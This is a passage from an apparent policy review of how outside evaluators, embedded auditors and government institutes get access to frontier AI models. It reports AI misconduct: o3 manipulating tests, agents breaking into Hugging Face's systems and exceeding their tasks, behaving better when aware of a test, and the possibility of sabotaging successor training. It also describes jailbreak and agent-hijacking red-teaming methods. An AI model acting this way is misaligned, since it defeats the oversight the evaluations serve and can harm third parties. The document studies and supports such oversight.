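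Their strongest answer is to the objection that the weights could be stolen. They propose secure enclaves, environments from which nobody can export data, and logs of each session. A researcher who never holds the weights can't leave them on a badly protected server. It remains unclear whether enclaves can handle the largest models, but a company could use a supervised room until they can.

They also deal fairly well with the kind of reconstruction Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. A developer can give each evaluator an interface limited to the task and watch for suspicious patterns of queries. Reconstruction takes many queries, which a named organization under contract would have trouble hiding. But developers may limit the interface so tightly that evaluators can't follow up a surprising result.

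Trade secrets that evaluators learn are harder to protect. Hurel and colleagues suggest sharing information only with those who need it and using contract terms that protect intellectual property. A contract gives the company grounds to sue after a leak, but the evaluator will still know how the company trains its models. A developer could therefore reasonably withhold the details of its training methods. It would have a weaker case for withholding a classifier's scores, which reveal little about how to build a better model.

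For evaluators' own security, the paper recommends strong logins, minimal permissions, expiring credentials, monitoring, and an assessment of each evaluator before it gets access. These measures are sensible, but METR already had several of them. It also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which attests that an organization's controls are suitably designed at a given moment, not that they work over time. Monitoring for unusual activity or a key that expired after a week could have cut the March theft short, but neither would have kept sensitive transcripts out of the wrong database in May. Keeping the data with the developer would have helped more than these measures.

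The controls offer little protection against a model that breaks out of its test environment, because the paper concentrates on human attackers and accidents. The paper also leaves open who would pay for the controls. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control but don't estimate the cost. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have staff to spare for this work.

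So a developer has weak grounds for refusing every request. If our researcher asked for the biology filter's scores, the developer could run the filter on its own machines, record every query and return only a few bytes per query. The scores would also help an attacker, so the developer would have to vet her and limit how long she had access. It would have much better reasons to refuse if she asked to retrain the main model toward any objective she chose, or to store the model's activations on a university server.

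## Testing before release and evaluators inside the companies

Developers let a few outsiders work with models that ordinary customers can't use yet. Until recently, this nearly always meant a short test just before a release. In 2026 several companies also began letting evaluators into their offices to examine how the companies train their models and what those models do for staff.

### How outsiders tested o3

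OpenAI's testing of its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, was unusual because researchers could apply to take part. In December 2024, shortly before releasing the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to request early access to its "next frontier models".

According to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, participants could develop new evaluations or build controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might seriously harm people or public security. OpenAI preferred scenarios that were impossible with models already in wide use. One of its three examples of suitable work was AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how harmful AI agents can be, so the call was open to at least some robustness research. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the participants' names or findings, so it is hard to say whether the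 program achieved anything.

OpenAI also relied on organizations it already worked with. In its questionnaire answers, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), along with the US and British government institutes. They received early checkpoints of o3 (snapshots saved during training) and later the final launch candidates.

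Such a test usually covers one kind of capability or risk. OpenAI lets outside teams use their own methods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work.

METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought the models could score higher on its benchmarks with more effort to draw out their abilities, so its results were closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. It still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

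Outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of the EU code's figure. An evaluator who runs out of time is much more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist. A developer that shortens the test will therefore tend to get more reassuring results, even if it never tries to influence the evaluator.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Evaluators may also publish their own reports, within the limits of their contracts.

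According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the arrangements for METR's first tests for OpenAI and Anthropic were even looser, because no formal agreement committed the companies to provide access.

### The gap between insiders and outsiders

A developer's staff may use a new model for months, while outsiders get days with it. The essay *Model access for third-parties* gives five reasons why company employees have better models than outside safety researchers do, and ranks them by how severe its writer expects them to become.

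The strictest limit on access is not releasing a model at all. In late June 2026, the most powerful internal models were not for sale at any price. The essay's writer expected a general release within weeks, but later gave perhaps a 10% chance that this would be the last generation on general sale. OpenAI has since decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent didn't keep to its assigned tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

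Delay comes second, and the essay estimates that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. That matters little when progress is slow, but it would matter a great deal if AI sped up AI research. The essay illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model:

| Date | Speed-up of software research with the best model | With a model three months older | Insiders' advantage |
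|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 |

These numbers are speculative, and the essay warns that they probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than it does programming. But the argument doesn't depend on them. As long as progress keeps accelerating, the same delay in weeks puts outsiders further and further behind.

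Filters are third, although safety researchers who replied to the essay said filters were already blocking their work. Cost is fourth. In the essay's optimistic view, philanthropists could pay for outsiders' computing if developers sold access without a markup. That may be true for a few large nonprofits, but it would not help a university researcher with a small grant. ITPro has reported that OpenAI's own researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day on average, and that some use more than $7,000. At the average rate, a $1,000 credit award would last less than two days.

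The essay lists the lack of fine-tuning last because it is mainly about using AI for research. According to the essay, developers have presumably tuned their internal models well for their own tasks, and most of the benefit should carry over to outsiders' work. One commenter objected that people who study AI systems, unlike people who use them, need fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of a model's reply. The commenter considered access for the two groups about equally important. Our researcher studies AI systems, so a newer model would be of limited use to her if it came behind the same filter, with no scores and no helpful-only version.

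The same commenter saw some reason to hope that outside access will become easier to provide. As AI companies grow and their models become more dangerous, the companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees, so they will have to build fine-tuning services that leak fewer secrets and resist misuse. Those services will also be easier to open to outsiders, but the companies would still have to choose to do so.

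### The case against testing only the final version

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that even a generous test of the finished model comes too late, and gives three reasons.

Outside testing just before release can miss serious risks for three reasons. First, some of the most serious failures could occur while the company is using the model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage the training of its successor. Second, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An outsider who has only the model can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers all of its agents, or what staff do when it raises an alarm. Third, a model may recognize that it is in a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may then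 behave better than it otherwise would.

Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Apollo says the incident happened so early in development that no test of the final version could have caught it.

That is right about timing, but evaluators inside the company might still not have predicted the attack. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from single models to groups of agents adds many more sources of variation. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion because it was working to become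 an embedded evaluator.

The argument for testing before release is weaker for jailbreaks than for scheming. Someone who wants biological weapons advice will try to jailbreak the released product, with its final filters and settings, so testing an early checkpoint would be a poor measure of that person's chances of success. Our researcher could do most of her work after release if the developer gave her permission and shared the filter's scores.

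### The first visits

Evaluators had begun working on internal systems before Apollo made its case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

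METR's and Redwood's visits to OpenAI were narrower but went further into the company's systems. Each sent one researcher to test the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. From July 21 to August 11, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

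OpenAI also let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They spent two days on site, then returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would not have solved this problem without more people or time.

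### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea and promised evaluators "employee-like access". The largest US developers later signed a voluntary White House accord that also called for outside assessment. CNBC noted that nobody had settled how much access evaluators would get, whom they would report to or who would pay them.

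The phrase "employee-like access" is ambiguous, since employees don't all see the same systems. In October, METR suggested a more exact standard, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access would achieve little if evaluators had too few resources or if their findings had no influence on decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. This would at least make it obvious if a developer withheld the evidence for one of its own claims.

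Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The choice was awkward because the two companies were already business partners.

In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Its employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, and Anthropic encourages them to do so. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a system with three levels:

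- At the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval.
- The top level comes close to an employee's access, and METR is so far the only organization there.

Anthropic compared this to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because big banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would still leave some unread. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that he is right about the volume. But the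 six should get much further by asking staff where to look than they would with only the files, and Krell preferred the arrangement to none.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments by Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the work a pilot. The four groups have quite different tasks and terms.

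Apollo has the largest team with a known size and schedule. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal the subversion. If all six work full time, they will spend a total of about 500 working days there, compared with the 18 that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had on site.

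METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR can sample the model at relevant stages of the run, read its attempts and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring a second time.

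Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring rule. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member in advance. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment. If the two disagree about access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

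Goodfire's arrangement is less like an outside assessment. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help fix problems, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked much like contract work, though he welcomed the help.

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | What they can see | Whom they can speak to |
|---|---|---|---|
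| METR at four companies, February–March 2026 | One month | Best internal models, with raw chains of thought | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people, three weeks | Code and documentation for the monitoring system | Some technical staff |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people; length unclear | Tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Employees, with Anthropic's encouragement |
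| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Staff on an approved list; others through OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts | Interviews not listed in its terms |
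| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Model internals and training runs | OpenAI's researchers |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics immediately said that these terms fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considered talking to staff important because evaluators learn from it what they are missing.

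Apollo's terms illustrate her point. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they can talk substantively. This would probably make an employee with a safety complaint hesitate to get in touch. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October may make the risk seem greater. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

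One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's pledge an "overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones raised a different objection, that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information from it on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

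OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. They can also ask the company to confirm in a formal statement what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

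The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. In effect, OpenAI argues that a limited pilot is a sensible way to begin, which is reasonable for a company with trade secrets to protect. Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, although it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced a month earlier, shows that a company can offer considerably more from the start.

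The OpenAI pilots are too new to have produced findings, and Transluce's staff don't start until early December. Outside work on Anthropic has moved faster. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development has added to concern that companies are getting close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

### How little of this concerns jailbreaks

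Almost all of this work tests whether a model might act against its developer. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI match the four claims in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), all of which concern scheming. Its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*. OpenAI's examples of outside tests on GPT-5 don't include jailbreaks.

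METR's attacks on monitoring systems come closest, but the attacker in these tests is the company's own AI agent. A monitor that catches an agent hiding its actions from OpenAI may not work against a customer who has found a clever way to ask about pathogens.

One exception is Apollo Research, which attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service before the company opened it to customers. That was a good time to look for a weakness that outsiders later exploited for less than a dollar. SecureBio's reviews at Anthropic may also cover the biology filter, although they are at the lowest level of access. Most other outsiders who attack unreleased safeguards do so through bug bounties or work at government institutes. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint attacks on the company's protections against biological misuse.

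The emphasis on scheming is understandable after a summer in which agents broke into other companies' systems without any customer asking them to. Jailbreaks are also easier to study from outside than training runs are. Still, an evaluator working inside the company would be well placed to ask for a filter's scores and thresholds.

The embedded programs offer academics little direct access. The evaluators are small organizations, and a university researcher who wanted to take part would in practice have to join one of them and, at OpenAI, pass the company's own review. She may still benefit from what the evaluators publish. Transluce plans to report which access requests OpenAI approved and declined, which would give other researchers a better idea of what they can realistically ask for. Our researcher could ask Transluce or METR to run her experiment on the biology filter, but it falls outside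 the work they have announced, and they would need OpenAI's agreement to add it.

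## Government institutes and legal powers to obtain access

Among outsiders, government testers have come closest to running our researcher's experiment. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart had much of what she wants when they attacked biology filters: the filter's scores, a helpful-only model for comparison, and no risk of a ban. The developers agreed to provide all of this. In the European Union, officials now have the legal power to demand access to a model, but independent researchers don't.

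### Voluntary agreements

Britain set up its institute in 2023 and has backed it with £360 million (about $480 million), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, but the public knows little about the detailed terms. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

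The US body began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the institute would also work closely with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

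The Trump administration later renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In autumn 2026 its name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, bringing the number of companies to five. Meta was not among them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The word "may" suggests that a company could comply while supplying only a model with its ordinary safeguards.

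Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. In spring 2026, though, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave its Mythos model for safety testing.

### What a government tester adds

Anthropic values government testers for their knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). This knowledge helps them judge whether an answer that got past a biology filter would help someone build a weapon. A university biologist can check such an answer against the published literature, but a government expert may also know from classified sources where real weapons programs ran into trouble.

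Governments also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so they can handle model outputs that a university would not want on its servers. A developer may find it easier to give a government institute a model without safeguards than to judge the security of each academic lab that asks for access.

### Joint tests of OpenAI's safeguards

In May 2025 the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations, to look for what had exposed a failed attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards during testing, which let them probe one part of the system at a time, and disabled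 the system that would have banned their accounts.

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks in rounds, by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for later tests based on earlier results.

This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. Some flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A researcher who tested only the classifier would probably have missed them.

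By the end of the exercise, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably attract attention and lose their account before finishing. That is plausible, but the exercise couldn't confirm it because account bans were turned off. An attacker might also spread the work over many accounts.

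The US center tested whether an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf. Early access helped the center learn how the system was built, and it later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, which at first looked useless because of the product's other protections. The center then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself and got past those protections about half the time.

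A successful attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites the user was logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The team attacked the public product, so an outsider with a customer account could in principle have found the same flaws, though the team's early knowledge of the design probably shortened its search.

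### Joint tests of Anthropic's filters

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It supplied models at several levels of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also had documents describing the filter's architecture, its known weaknesses and specific requests that Anthropic prohibited. The teams had daily contact at critical stages.

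The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack without removing the underlying weakness. The testers also built a system that gradually improved a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its filters in September 2025.

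Without knowing the architecture, our researcher would have had trouble producing the finding that led to the redesign. She might have found a similar jailbreak, but she couldn't easily have shown that it belonged to a class of attacks.

### What the institutes publish

Most of what the public knows about these exercises comes from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12, 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long. It credits the companies with providing the necessary access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refers readers to them for the findings. NIST did much the same.

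Neither company said how many attempts the testers made on its biology safeguards or how often they succeeded. The British institute thought OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or compare the result with the rate at which Anthropic's own testers broke its older filter. The "approximately 50%" for ChatGPT Agent is the only success rate in either post, and OpenAI doesn't say how many trials it is based on.

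The British institute has released some of its own results more quickly. Its findings on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and The Star reported that security experts cited them widely.

In July 2026 the institute reported on AI agents that had access to the live internet. According to Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, but one run could contain several actions, so these weren't necessarily 17 separate failures. A fair comparison with other models would also need the number of runs for each. The counts alone can't establish an agent's intentions, though Callahan treats the results as evidence of deception. They also don't show how well a filter would resist a person trying to defeat it, because they cover only the agents' own conduct.

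The US center stopped publishing its safety assessments, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, describes some disorder at the center. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

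Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Either way, outsiders never see the results of the center's tests, so they can't judge how good the tests are.

The White House had also not published its voluntary framework for testing frontier models by September 10, although it finalized the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organizations on both the left and the right had asked for its publication.

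### How Britain lost early access and regained it

The British institute's access depends on the US government as well as the companies. On June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it would have had difficulty complying otherwise. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that four days after the order, a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested both models before release.

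Anthropic launched its next model, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 without first giving it to the UK institute, although comparable US organizations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic gave no public explanation. That month it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

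Three weeks later, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either US testers finished with Mythos and Fable early enough for the British to see them before release, or the government had not applied the policy strictly.

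The United States relented in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). He had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

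The institute's money, expertise and good record with both companies did not protect its access in September. A university has less to bargain with. Members of Parliament had warned in July that British scientists could lose important technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026).

### Whether academics can get in through an institute

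An academic can get money from the British institute more easily than access to a closed model. One source is the institute's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research and is supported by OpenAI and Microsoft. In Security On Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI argues for independent teams that test different assumptions and approaches. However, a grant does not seem to entitle its holder to the unreleased models or classifier scores that the institute's own testers receive. The academic could spend the money on queries or on renting machines to run an open-weight model, but would probably have to work at the institute to use its privileged access.

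The US center's best-documented recent research partnership is with a company, Scale AI. The two worked on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts wrote the questions to resemble realistic requests because existing tests had focused on openly harmful ones. Scale tested about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

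This is useful background for robustness research, because an attacker does not need a jailbreak if the model answers an ambiguous question anyway. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for others to check. The outside organization in this partnership supplied a test to the government. The partnership does not appear to have given other researchers access to closed models.

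### Legal power in the European Union

Government testers in Britain and the United States need a developer's permission to access its models. With a legal power to obtain access, the developer can no longer refuse, but it matters who holds that power and whether anyone else can use it.

| Arrangement | Is the developer bound? | Who gets access | What an independent academic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
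| UK and US institute agreements | Voluntary | Government testers | No direct access |
| EU AI Act | Yes, by law | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | A chance of appointment |
| EU code of practice | Only if it signs | Outside evaluators the developer accepts | A chance to apply for free access |
| State audit measures | Depends on the measure | Private auditors | No direct access |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires | No direct access |
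| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Yes, by law | Researchers approved by a regulator | A legal route to platform data |

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models through the AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from these companies. If those are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate models to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

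For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover classifier scores and perhaps gradients, though a company might dispute a particular request. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute could not threaten a comparable penalty when it lost access to Mythos 5.1.

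The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so an academic could take part. But the Commission would choose the subject, and confidentiality rules would limit what the academic could say about the company's secrets. A researcher with an idea for testing the biology filter can't use Article 92 to demand the scores. She could tell the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel about a weakness and hope they pursue it. The power is a few months old, and the Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation under it.

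### The EU code and "appropriate" access

Companies can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

Under the safety chapter, signatories bring in qualified outside evaluators before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. It defines "appropriate" access only by reference to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own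 three levels of access. They suggest that text access might be enough for a minor update, while full internal access might suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. This interpretation is sensible, but it doesn't bind the AI Office or the companies.

Independent academics could benefit more from the chapter's provisions on models already in use. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including any chains of thought. They must also provide the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules. That promise resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

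These terms would give our researcher a helpful-only model for comparison and protect her account while she attacked the filter. They do not specifically mention classifier scores. The company decides how many evaluators are adequate and whether she meets its criteria. If it turns her down, she can complain to the AI Office but has no right of her own to access the model. It is unclear how fully the signatories have implemented this part of the code.

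### Auditors in the United States

Several US states have considered relying on private auditors. In California, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and meet professional standards before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would not itself give them access to any model. California's SB 813, in its original form, would let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection from lawsuits over harm their systems caused. Illinois's SB 315 is also part of the debate over outside audits of large AI developers.

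Such measures can make independent scrutiny more common, but they don't open it to everyone. An auditor gets the access the audit requires, works within its scope and usually owes the company confidentiality. An academic could join or advise an auditing firm, but these measures don't give her a general right to run her own experiments.

OpenAI would prefer the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access, and calls for a stronger federal center. The claim about states is reasonable, especially for tests that draw on classified information. But the center would need far more than $10 million a year, and it would have to resume publishing for its work to inform anyone outside government.

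The White House accord of September 2026 gives the center no new power to obtain models. The administration met the signatories on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance.

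The accord includes Meta, which was not part of the US testing agreements. However, each company hires its own auditor, and the announced milestones don't specify what the auditor must be able to see. According to ITPro, OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the evaluators already working there may be among the first to benefit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that encouraging companies to set up their own evaluations leaves the role of government testing unclear.

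### A legal right for researchers: the EU's platform data rules

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already lets outside researchers obtain information from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers choose their own questions within the law's scope, which covers "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, and how well the companies reduce them.

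A researcher applies to a national regulator for access to a company's data. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. She must also explain why she needs it and commit to publishing her results free of charge. If the regulator approves her, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.

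A separate provision of the same article covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. A wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can apply directly to the company for this data.

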